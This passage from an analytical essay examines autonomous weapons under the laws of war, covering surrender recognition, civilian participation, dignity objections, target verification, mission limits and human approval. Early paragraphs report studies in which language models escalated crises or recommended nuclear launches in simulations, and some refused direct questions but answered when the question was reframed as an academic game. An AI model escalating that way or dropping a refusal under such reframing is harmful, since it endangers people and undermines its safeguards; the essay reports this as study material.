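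Other studies concern whole wars. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews several, including a simulation among invented nations in which most models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had frontier models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis, and the norm against nuclear use did not restrain them. Models also differ widely in how much they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier test in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

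Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests how models' recommendations vary when only the language of the prompt changes. Nine models each read the same nine rounds of a dispute between two fictional countries and chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10 for the next round, where 10 was a nuclear launch. According to the benchmark's summary, some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

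These results are not reliable predictions of what a model would do with a real weapon. In Touchent's game, only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once and could not provoke retaliation, so a model trying only to win had a strong reason to launch. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike and took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. Choosing a national strategy is also very different from deciding whether a particular person is a fighter.

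The instability matters more for weapons than the escalation does. Work cited in the benchmark paper shows that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide. If rephrasing the orders could move an estimate of *p* from 88% to 93%, the estimate would be useless for applying a 90% threshold. Testers would have to vary the wording and the language as well as the scenes, and repeat each case several times, so the 3,000 trials would cover far fewer scenes than they do for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image.

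## Judgements that may not reduce to probabilities

Some decisions would be hard for a machine even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated. A man with his hands up may be surrendering or luring someone closer, and a woman on the telephone may be directing mortar fire or talking to her sister. A soldier may also decide not to shoot when the law allows it.

When critics say that machines can't make such decisions, they may mean that today's machines make them badly. Tests can settle that, though the answer may be out of date within a year. Critics may instead mean that no machine ever could. That claim needs an argument about what the task requires, because failed tests only show that the machines tested so far were not good enough. Or they may mean that a machine should not decide even if it would decide well, which is a moral claim that an error rate can neither prove nor refute.

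### Recognising surrender

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) examines whether robots could obey this rule. He grants that a robot might pick out soldiers, for instance by detecting a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. Recognising surrender is harder because the robot must also identify what the soldier is doing, such as dropping his weapon, leaving cover and raising his hands. The signs also vary between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew, for example, typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out.

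Sparrow thinks that, because the signs of surrender vary, recognising it means recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. People are very good at reading intentions, and can often tell when an enemy is pretending to surrender in order to attack, which the law forbids as perfidy. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for these weapons, similarly argues in *Army of None* (2018) that an enemy who learned which gesture a robot accepts could make it and keep advancing.

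Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law doesn't require a machine to work out what soldiers secretly intend. Soldiers who want to surrender have to make this clear, and the recognised ways of doing so usually leave them unable to fight. The machine therefore has to recognise discarded weapons, raised hands or a white flag.

Wood seems right about the law, and his reading also suggests how a robot should handle tricks. Suppose one in ten of the enemy soldiers it meets wants to surrender, and 90% of those raise their hands. If 1% of the others raise their hands as a trick, a soldier with raised hands is 91% likely to be sincere. If 20% of the others do, that probability falls to 33%, and a robot that fired whenever a trick was more likely than not would shoot everyone with raised hands, including the sincere ones. It would be better for the robot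 to ignore this probability and treat raised hands as surrender until the person does something hostile. A robot guarding nobody can take that risk even in situations where a human soldier standing in the open could not.

Sparrow expects that under this policy enemies would "surrender" whenever such a robot came near and resume fighting once it had gone. A robot also can't usually take prisoners. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into the attempt, its processing and its completion, and a robot that merely holds fire deals only with the attempt. Sparrow thinks soldiers who have surrendered may rejoin the fighting if no human unit arrives to take them prisoner within a reasonable time. He fears armies would then come to suspect every surrender to a robot.

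None of this shows that recognition is impossible, and Sparrow says a sufficiently sophisticated machine could do it. In 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Wood holds that machines can already do it reliably, but his evidence is two 2015 reports of what South Korean sentry guns could supposedly do. Neither Wood nor Sparrow gives an error rate.

Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and ordinary software can now track a person's arms in video. At close range and in good light, a system built in 2026 could probably recognise raised hands very well, so Sparrow's timetable looks too pessimistic for that case. Recognising them from the air is harder, because in drone images like those that Zhang and Su studied, a person may be only four pixels wide, which leaves about one pixel for a hand. Tests would also have to include people who can't make the standard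 gesture, such as a man with a broken arm or one carrying a wounded friend.

Sparrow describes three standards a robot could be held to: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they took every reasonable care, or something close to perfection. Suppose soldiers in the field shoot 5% of the people who try to surrender to them, and careful soldiers would shoot 2%. A robot that shot 3% would save lives by replacing the soldiers but still fall short of what an army demands of each of them. Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards. The careful soldier's standard seems the least a state should accept, because an enemy who surrenders doesn't deserve less protection just because the other side sent a robot.

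Some of Sparrow's solutions would make surrender easier to recognize, or make recognizing it unnecessary. Every unit could carry a radio beacon that signals surrender, but insurgents would probably not have one, and a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to a machine. A robot could ask a person before each attack, but not when the enemy is jamming its radio. Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to use the weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to see, as with submerged submarines.

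Whether anyone may use a machine that can't reliably recognise surrender depends partly on how long it operates alone. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which can run for up to 40 minutes before it hits. If the ship surrenders in the meantime, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, because whoever fired had checked the target first. A weapon on a "long leash" might spend months hunting every warship in a wide area, and nobody would have checked the ship it hits. If it could strike any of 50 ships, each with a 1% chance of having surrendered, the chance that at least one has surrendered is 39%.

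Sparrow remains undecided about the long leash. He suspects that a low average risk may not satisfy the duty of care owed to each crew, and that such a weapon comes close to an order to take no prisoners, which the law forbids. Wood similarly thinks a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, so a weapon must either recognise people who are out of the fight or operate in a way that spares them, for example by striking only once. These are good reasons to restrict machines that miss surrenders, but they would not apply to a machine that recognised surrender as well as a careful soldier does.

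### Civilians who take part in the fighting

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must also be to support one side against the other. Under this guidance, a civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position is taking a direct part, while one who drives the same ammunition from a factory to a port is not. The two might look the same in footage from a camera above the road.

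Carrying a gun is also a poor guide to whether someone is a combatant. In Afghanistan, Scharre regularly saw men who were not Taliban but carried weapons to protect their property from bandits. Wood lists several ways of taking part in hostilities that are hard to observe, including acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by mobile phone and carrying supplies to fighters.

Wood recommends a cautious program that treats all such people as civilians until it has conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting. It would check whether a person is armed and whether they are using the weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target, for example by aiming it at friendly troops or civilians. Wood thinks object recognition can make both checks. He concedes that when nobody is fighting, a machine could hardly distinguish fighters from civilians, but adds that soldiers couldn't either.

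His program avoids the hardest judgements, but not all of them. Suppose a shopkeeper aims a gun at soldiers who are looting his shop. He doesn't meet the ICRC's third condition, because he is defending himself against a crime, not helping the other side. The soldiers' army might send a robot that detects only a man aiming a gun at its troops.

As of 2026, machines probably do well at the visible part of this task when they have a clear view, and much worse at the rest. The drone-defence simulations suggest that more capable models will help, but telling drones apart is much easier than judging why a person is making a phone call.

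A machine might still be able to judge a person's purpose. Soldiers infer it from evidence such as where someone is going, whom they call and what happens next. A machine that intercepted the call and understood the language might know more than a soldier watching through binoculars. When neither has the evidence, the situation makes the judgement difficult for both, and the rule on doubt protects the civilian from both.

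A state can avoid most of the problem by requiring imminence, because the robot then doesn't have to decide whether a supply driver counts as a participant. The robot would let lookouts and drivers go, including some who would later help to kill soldiers. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a machine working among civilians.

### Declining to kill

Scharre's best-known example comes from his service in Afghanistan, in 2004 according to Burt's (2018) review of his book. His sniper team had climbed a mountain near the Pakistani border at night, and at sunrise it was in plain view of a village. A girl of about five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked in a long loop around the soldiers, watching them. They heard the chirp of a radio and later realised that she had been reporting their position. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived and a gunfight began. Afterwards the men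 discussed what they would do in a similar situation, and they considered catching the person and searching for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting the girl.

Scharre believes shooting the girl would have been legal, because the law sets no minimum age for combatants and she was scouting for the enemy, but he is sure it would have been wrong. He concludes that a machine programmed to follow the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

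That goes too far, because the law permits attacks on people who take part in hostilities but never requires them. Arkin's governor would have held fire unless an order covered her, and Wood's cautious program would have treated her as a civilian unless it had conclusive evidence. According to Scharre, the soldiers understood the radio only later, so the rule on doubt would have protected her while she was in view. The legal premise is also open to dispute. The ICRC's guidance discusses an unarmed civilian who sends targeting information by radio or telephone from a restaurant, and suggests that troops who firmly control the area may have to capture that person rather than attack. But many military lawyers reject this part of the guidance, and Scharre's team did not control the area.

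George Orwell described a legally simpler case from the Spanish Civil War. He had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he didn't, because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not an enemy. An engineer can program a robot never to attack children, but would be unlikely to anticipate a case like Orwell's and write a rule for it.

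Older software could spare only the people its rules described. Language models can respond to circumstances that nobody listed, and a model from 2026 would almost certainly advise against shooting the girl in Scharre's story. That would be weak evidence of judgement, because the story has been in print since 2018 and the model may have learned the expected answer. Its advice might also change with the wording of the prompt, as models' advice did in the simulated crises. A fair test would use new cases in many wordings and include some in which people would die if the robot held fire, since a model could pass the others without judgement by always recommending mercy.

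Some people would say that no machine could be merciful, because mercy requires fellow feeling. If so, a machine can't have Orwell's motive, but it could still hold fire when he would have. The man Orwell spared would presumably care more about not being shot than about the motive.

A better reason to hesitate over letting machines decide whom to spare is that the risk may fall on people who haven't agreed to it. The Rangers accepted the danger of letting the girl go, and they faced the gunfight that followed. A robot alone on the mountain would risk only itself, so its designers could make it very lenient. If it were guarding soldiers, its leniency would put their lives at risk. The soldiers should at least know the rule in advance, and a person should handle such cases whenever there is time to ask one.

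### Giving machines better reasons for their beliefs

Devitt opens with Scharre's story and argues that an ethical weapon would need to understand its situation. She proposes to build this understanding from two theories of knowledge. Bayesian epistemology treats a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which the machine revises as evidence arrives. Virtue epistemology is concerned with whether a belief is true because of the believer's skill. In its standard example, a gust of wind blows an archer's arrow into the bullseye. The shot is accurate, but the archer can't take credit for it.

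Devitt illustrates the difference with a soldier in a tank who is about to fire at a building. Her data feed, which has always been reliable, shows civilians walking past. An enemy has replaced the feed with a fake, but by coincidence real civilians are also walking past. Her belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, yet she doesn't know that the civilians are there, because she would have believed it even if the street had been empty. A machine could likewise report a well-calibrated probability that was correct this time by luck.

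Her combined design lets an autonomous drone navigate and classify what it sees on the basis of rational belief, even when it is uncertain. Before it uses lethal force, the drone must have appropriate human input and "reflective knowledge", which means that it also examines how it arrived at the belief and whether that process was reliable.

This is a sensible addition to the certainty threshold, because it checks where *p* came from as well as how high it is. The machine could check whether its sensors were independent, whether the scene resembled its training data, and whether an enemy could have faked the input. It is less clear how to build the full version. Devitt suggests layers of Bayesian models, with higher layers representing general principles that guide the lower ones, but says only that future weapons may achieve reflective knowledge this way. Her example is the Tomahawk missile,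 which corrects its course by comparing the ground below with stored maps. This shows that a weapon can navigate reliably, but not that it can assess beliefs about people.

Better knowledge would not have saved the girl either. A machine with perfect reflective knowledge would have been certain that she was a lookout, which would have removed the doubt that protected her. Devitt doesn't claim otherwise, and she offers her framework for use alongside a moral one. She expressly leaves aside the argument that death by machine is an affront to human dignity.

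### Whether killing by calculation is an insult to human dignity

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Repugnance alone is a weak argument, since people have also found many harmless things repugnant. The dignity argument tries to give a reason for it. Heyns was among its best-known defenders, and it goes roughly as follows:

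1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a claim to be treated as a particular human being and not merely as an example of a category.
2. Killing someone can respect this claim only if a person considers that individual's life and could decide to spare it.
3. When an autonomous weapon matches someone to a target profile, no person considers that individual, and the machine can't grasp what a life is worth.
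4. Such a killing therefore wrongs the victim, even if the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake.

If this is right, raising *c* to 100% wouldn't help. The argument also doesn't depend on a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so better machines wouldn't refute it unless they came to understand the value of a life as people do.

One reply is that artillery and mines don't deliberate either. A gunner who shells a road behind a hill never sees the people he kills, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of ordinary warfare has always violated it. Defenders of the argument can accept this for mines, which many states have banned, but artillery is a harder case for them. They can say that the gunner at least decides to fire at a particular place and time, whereas someone who launches a long-range autonomous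 weapon doesn't know where or when it will strike. That difference is real, but it concerns control more than respect for the victim, because the gunner knows nothing about the people on the road either.

Another reply is that preventing wrongful deaths also honours dignity. One of Wood's examples is a good test of this, although his paper is about the law's distinction between civilians and fighters rather than dignity. An army wants to destroy a command centre in a city, where between five and ten civilians work among the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five of the civilians, because it confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols. Wood argues that the law would normally require the army to use the drone.

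If there are ten civilians inside, the drone saves at least five of them. It would be strange to tell a cleaner that using the bomb would have shown her more respect. A defender of dignity can reply that dignity limits what may be done to each person and isn't a quantity to maximise, much as a deontologist won't kill one innocent person to save two. That reply is harder to accept here, because the alternative to the drone is a bomb that kills the same people and others as well.

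But the example compares the drone only with a bomb. A remotely operated drone with a person watching the video might kill no cleaners, since people can usually tell a mop from a rifle. The autonomous drone is therefore the better choice for saving lives only when jamming or lack of time rules out such alternatives.

The example also shows a weakness in Wood's legal argument. He holds that only people can carry out attacks, so the attack is the decision to send the drone against the command centre. The cleaners it shoots are incidental harm, just as they would be with the bomb. On this view, the law limits wrongful engagements mainly through *H*, not through *c*. Soldiers who stormed the building and shot cleaners without looking properly would be breaking the law. But if an army sent a drone that made the same mistakes, the killings could be lawful incidental harm, provided the total was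 not excessive and no less harmful method was feasible. A state should avoid this by applying a certainty threshold to each person the machine fires at, however the law defines an attack.

The dignity argument seems too weak to support a complete ban on its own, since it would also rule out much artillery fire. But it gives a reason to prefer a human decision when one is feasible, especially when the target is not threatening anyone. It has little force when a machine stops a gunman in the middle of a massacre, because his actions make him a target and pausing to consider his life could let him kill more people. It has no force against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

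### Ethics as an engineering problem

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to how engineers and philosophers frame the whole subject. She told Computer Weekly that war is "not an engineering problem". She develops this in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), arguing that people can make moral decisions because they live among others who can be hurt, who depend on them and who will judge them. She contrasts trust in engineering, which means that a system works as intended, with trust between people, which rests on knowing that each can harm the other. She concludes that no AI system can reason morally in this sense.

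Schwarz's main target is a group of scholars who defend autonomous weapons partly because the weapons would relieve people of terrible choices. One of them welcomes this because it would spare people the psychological burden of deciding. Schwarz objects that this view treats the harm to the person who kills as the moral problem and overlooks the person who dies. This is a powerful criticism, since a choice that is tragic because someone will die is no less tragic when a machine makes it.

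Her claim that no machine could reason morally is harder to assess, because it concerns what moral reasoning is rather than what machines can do. She draws on work arguing that human decisions involve imagining possible futures, can be unexpected, and are made by people who expect to be judged. A 2026 language model can describe possible futures and give surprising answers, but it doesn't expect judgement in the way an officer does, and it doesn't live among other people. These differences are a reason to keep an officer answerable for the machine's use, but they don't show that it would choose the wrong target.

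Her argument also applies to many human decisions. An analyst who compares a casualty estimate with a cut-off is treating the people in the building as numbers. Schwarz partly accepts this, since *Crimes of Dispassion*, which she wrote with Renic, places autonomous weapons within a long history of systematic killing. They argue that such killing devalues its victims and weakens the moral agency of those who carry it out. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) adds that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" from militaries that rely heavily on AI.

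If she is right, a rule based on *c*, *T* and *H* may lead officers to feel that once an attack meets the limits, they have nothing left to decide. This would not show up in any of the rule's numbers, but an army could look for signs of it by recording how often officers call off attacks that meet every limit. If that figure fell to almost zero after the machines arrived, either the limits would have become very good or the officers would have stopped asking whether they should attack. Someone would have to review individual cases to find out which.

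## Who verifies the target, and when

An officer can call off an attack only if someone knows what the weapon is about to hit. With an autonomous weapon, often nobody knows this at launch. The officer chooses a category, such as mobile rocket launchers in a certain valley, and hours later the weapon finds an individual launcher, or a lorry that it misidentifies as one. Under the law of armed conflict, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges those planning or ordering an attack to do "everything feasible" to check that the target is lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether an officer can do that before the weapon has found a specific target.

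### From a category to a target

Armed forces usually choose a target in several steps. Sari describes NATO's procedure for planned attacks. Analysts find possible targets, build a file on each and test the intelligence behind it. Officers and lawyers check whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander ranks and approves the targets that remain. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the object in front of them is the one in the file. When a target appears unexpectedly, a single team may do the same checks in quick succession.

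An autonomous weapon takes over only the end of this process, because it has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters. People still decide which kinds of object it may attack, where it may look and how close a match it needs. It is therefore too simple to ask whether a person or a machine selects the target. Sari asks instead who performs each part of the verification, and he finds four parts:

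1. Gathering information about the possible target and its surroundings.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Deciding the legal status of the target, meaning whether it is a military objective that no special rule protects.
4. Singling out the target, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the information and the legal decision were about.

Singling out a target is a step that is easy to overlook. The planners whose bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade may have had sound reasons for attacking the warehouse they meant to hit, but those reasons did not apply to the embassy.

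Courts have also insisted on assessing targets individually. After the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, an international tribunal asked whether any credible intelligence had supported treating the specific target as military, and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the appeals judges refused to assess attacks by the character of the zone where they took place. Sari concludes that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets as a class does not establish whether a particular object detected by a sensor is one.

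Attackers must try to verify that their targets are military, but they are not required to guarantee it. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" this, because they thought it unrealistic. But attackers must keep checking until the attack. The British military manual, for example, tells officers to keep reviewing their target lists, since an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out.

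### Whether an officer can finish the job at launch

Sari's main argument is that the duty to verify the target continues after launch. Verification requires an individual target, and there is none yet when the officer activates the weapon. The officer can decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets, but cannot classify a particular radar that has not been found. The duty to weigh incidental harm against military advantage also continues after launch, because the harm depends on where the target is and who is near it.

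In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a person activates the weapon, much as the rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes between activation and the strike, the ICRC wants commanders to make sure before launch that every possible strike would be lawful.

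Sari objects that the line between technical and legal tasks is unclear, because a machine that compares a shape with a stored profile is already gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are parts of the legal duty. Sari also argues that if only people may make legal assessments, and one of those assessments is possible only after launch, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC doesn't, since it wants to prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Sari thinks the ICRC must therefore give up the claim that machines may never perform any part of the assessment. Article 57 establishes who is responsible for verification without limiting the tools they may use.

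The ICRC has a better reply to the dilemma than Sari acknowledges. A person can know something about every member of a group without inspecting each one. If only enemy warships can enter a stretch of sea, the officer knows before launch that any ship the weapon detects there will be a lawful target, barring a surrender. Which of those ships the weapon then hits makes almost no legal difference. The ICRC asks for strict limits on these weapons largely because officers could not know this in advance without such limits.

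Where civilians mix with fighters, the officer doesn't know this, and the machine's classification determines whether the attack hits a lawful target. Sari describes that situation more accurately. The ICRC responds that nobody should use the weapon there.

Both views leave the officer with duties after launch. The ICRC says that people must keep their information current during the attack where feasible, and must cancel an attack that has become unlawful. Sari sees three ways to judge incidental harm once the machine has found a target. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, which takes time. It can make the judgement itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or designers can program it to break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian objects nearby, which would greatly reduce its military usefulness. Breaking off seems the right default for a weapon out of contact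 with its operators, although it protects only the people the sensors detect.

### Two weapons compared

Sari tests his analysis on two configurations. The first is modelled on the Harpy, the loitering munition that attacks radars. The second is a hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with software that recognises targets in camera images. In standard use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari's version searches an area for two categories of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, whose positions nobody knows at launch.

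| Part of the duty | Harpy | Imagined system based on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar signals in an area that people chose | The weapon searches the area with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares each signal with a stored library, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon compares each image with features it has learned, to a level of certainty that people set |
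| Deciding legal status | People, before launch, for one category | People, before launch, for each category |
| Singling out the target | The weapon, just before it dives | The weapon, which also ranks the targets, divides its attacks among them and tracks them |

People decide legal status in both cases, but the imagined system does much more of the remaining verification. The Harpy recognises a radar by its hostile signal, which also defines the category of lawful target. If the radar switches off before impact, the Harpy aborts. A camera can recognise a gun only by its appearance, which is an indirect sign of its legal status, so an old self-propelled gun on display outside a museum could match the target profile perfectly.

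The imagined system also has to track a vehicle between detecting it and hitting it. If the vehicle drives behind a building and a different one comes out, the earlier check no longer applies. Under the Norwegian military manual, soldiers must identify a person again after losing sight of them, and designers could build in the same rule. Sari is also concerned that software that learns partly changes the legal decision people made before launch if it adjusts its own target profile or certainty threshold.

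Even the Harpy verifies only the radar. The radar's signal carries no information about the families in the apartment block next door, so people must address incidental harm in some other way, usually by choosing where to use the weapon.

### Limits on area, duration, targets and attacks

When nobody approves each strike, commanders can still control what the weapon is likely to encounter. A simple approximation shows how:

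*expected wrongful engagements ≈ civilian objects examined × chance of mistaking each one for a target*

Better software reduces the chance of a mistake. A smaller area and a shorter flight reduce the number of civilian objects the weapon examines. The type of target affects both. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that listens for a type of military submarine, which is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, with one that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers, which could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

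A cap on the number of attacks does little to prevent the first mistake, but it stops the weapon from repeating that mistake before somebody has looked at the result. The ICRC includes such a cap among its proposed restrictions.

The US military has used such limits for decades. Work (2021), who was the Pentagon's second-ranking official from 2014 to 2017, describes several examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. CAPTOR was a deep-water mine that entered service in 1979 and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It could wait for a long time without much risk to civilians, because it did not respond to surface ships and there was nothing civilian at that depth. Friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were and kept away.

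LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that the US developed after the 1991 Gulf War, was meant to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A radio link would have let a person check the target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

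The area a weapon has to search also grows with time, because targets move. A ship travelling at 30 knots can be anywhere within about 9 km of its last known position after ten minutes, an area of about 270 square kilometres. After an hour, the radius is 56 km and the area is about 9,700 square kilometres, 36 times as large. A weapon that has to search that whole area will encounter far more ships that nobody had considered at launch.

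### Ten minutes at sea and a day over a town

*Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions about each but no answers. Two invented missions show how much the answers depend on the setting.

In the first mission, a navy believes that enemy missile boats are operating in a square of open sea 20 km across. An officer launches a missile that will search the square for any vessel of that type. It can strike only once and will run out of fuel after ten minutes. A patrol aircraft has just surveyed the area. A merchant ship at 20 knots covers about 6 km in ten minutes, so the officer needs to know only about ships inside the square or within 6 km of it. There are two, and neither looks much like a missile boat. If the missile has a 0.1% chance of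 mistaking each of them for one, the chance of a wrongful engagement is about 0.2%.

This officer nearly meets the ICRC's standard, except for those two ships, which a smaller search area could exclude. According to Sari's analysis, the missile still has to single out its target, but it has few opportunities to make a mistake. A crew might surrender during the ten minutes, but this is unlikely before anyone has attacked them.

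In the second mission, an aircraft with six small missiles circles over a town for a day, looking for military lorries. The officer studies the streets at five in the morning, when they are nearly empty. By noon the market is open, families are loading their belongings onto lorries, and a military lorry that stood alone at dawn is parked beside a clinic. Suppose 500 civilian lorries pass under the aircraft during the day, giving the software 250 times as many opportunities for error as it had at sea. If the chance of a mistake is still 0.1% for each lorry and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 39%.

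The officer's dawn survey provides almost no information about conditions at noon. The ICRC considers towns especially difficult for this reason, and because damage to something like a power station can harm people far from the explosion.

Tighter limits on time and place would lower the risk. If only 20 civilian lorries are on the road between five and six, limiting the mission to that hour lowers the chance of a wrongful engagement to 2%. If the aircraft may attack only inside a military depot that two civilian lorries visit during that hour, the chance is 0.2%, the same as at sea. But the aircraft will then miss most of the military lorries in the town. An army that wants to attack those too needs someone to look at each one before the aircraft fires.

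### Approving each attack

The case for human approval is strongest when the aircraft is over the town. It has hours to spare, and an officer watching the video can notice a family on top of the load. The officer can also telephone someone who knows that the town is evacuating, which the machine cannot find out. Approval at this stage lets a person assess an individual target, which was not possible at launch.

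Work opposes a rule requiring human supervision of every weapon. He cites an American bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. They strike within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. Work fears the rule would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which kill more bystanders.

That is a good argument against having a person approve every submunition, but it is weak against having a person approve every attack, because one person can look at the column of tanks just before the bomb opens. Work accepts checks at intermediate steps where they are feasible and valuable. US policy doesn't classify the bomb as autonomous, because a person has chosen the group of vehicles.

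Sari derives a more flexible rule from the words "everything feasible". If people can verify the target more reliably than the machine can, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. If their involvement would slow the attack so much that it lost its military benefit, the law may allow the machine to perform all the remaining checks, provided it can do so with the required certainty. The obvious example is a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

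An army could avoid this rule by buying a weapon that makes human checks infeasible because it is too fast or has no radio. The ICRC closes this loophole by holding that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed, such as a warning or a final check by a person. If a slower weapon with a video link would achieve the same aim and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. The army should therefore compare the precautions each weapon allows when it chooses one, rather than waiting until after launch to consider what is feasible.

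### Over-reliance and time pressure

Approval protects civilians only if the person who approves checks the targets. Suppose a machine proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong. A careful officer rejects eight of the wrong ones and, by mistake, five of the right ones, so the army attacks 87 targets, two of them wrongly. A hurried officer rejects only one target, a wrong one, so the army attacks 99, nine of them wrongly, though the records still show that a human approved every attack.

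In practice, officers may verify targets hurriedly. According to +972, Israeli personnel often spent about 20 seconds on each man marked by Lavender, mostly to confirm that he was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. That check could reveal a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. The Israeli military says its analysts must examine each target independently. Lavender is only an advisory system, but an officer who approves an autonomous weapon's targets would face the same temptation to trust a system that is usually right.

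People under pressure also make mistakes when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Work attributes this to the mental overload of commanders dealing with gunboats and possible aircraft attacks at once. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending. Work also cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in the war in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by people.

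These cases show that human checks can fail, but they don't measure how often operators approve a wrong target, or how much more often they do so when a machine has proposed it. An army could measure this by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many each officer approves. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Using this test in real operations would require a safeguard to keep approved test targets from being struck.

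Armies could also make the check easier to do well by limiting how many targets an officer reviews in an hour and showing the officer the image before the machine's verdict. A separate source of information would help even more, since an image that misled the machine may also mislead the officer.

### Certification instead of control

In her 2019 essay in Technology and Society, Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former fighter pilot, doubts that such approval counts as control. "Meaningful human control" could mean that someone presses a launch button 4,000 miles away, or watches a video feed until impact and can abort. She thinks the person watching often has too little time and too much information. Even with perfect attention, people need about half a second to see a problem and react. She cites research in which time pressure led military personnel to overlook relevant evidence.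 In her former job, a pilot about to release a weapon also had to fly the aircraft and watch for missiles.

She instead proposes two levels of certification. A senior person would certify the target and the conditions under which attacking it is legitimate. Engineers and the military would certify that the weapon can find that target, adapt to changes and obey the rules of engagement better than people would in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents, so that industry shares the burden of proof.

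If a hurried officer catches one error in ten in uncertain engagements, a system that makes half as many errors to begin with would spare more civilians than the officer's check. But Cummings held in 2019 that moving targets still needed human control, and that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors. Her example of a weapon that already outperforms a pilot is the Tomahawk, which flies to a building that people have chosen. It isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definitions, so its record is weak evidence about machines that choose among moving vehicles.

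The testing problem remains, and a certificate can't reflect what has changed since the tests. An officer with a current view of the town may learn at noon that its residents are evacuating, while the certificate dates from last year. Nominal control protects nobody, but that is also a reason to give officers more time and better information wherever the mission allows.

An army can certify a system and also have an officer approve each attack it proposes. If a certified system gets 2% of its proposals wrong and an attentive officer stops half of those, about 1% of the attacks will be wrongful. The danger is that the officer will trust the certificate and stop checking, which would leave the figure at 2%.

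A certificate would be most useful if it applied only to the target type, kind of area, maximum flight time and number of attacks for which the tests are valid. A missile certified for ten minutes over open sea would then need new tests before anyone could send it over a town. Cummings similarly wants the person at the upper level to certify the conditions as well as the target.

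## How much risk of wrongful killing to accept

No amount of testing can show that an autonomous weapon will never attack the wrong person, so certifying one means accepting some failures. Someone has to decide how many wrongful engagements are acceptable. According to one influential argument, the weapons should be ruled out before that question arises, because nobody could fairly take the blame for what the weapons do.

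### Whether anyone can be blamed

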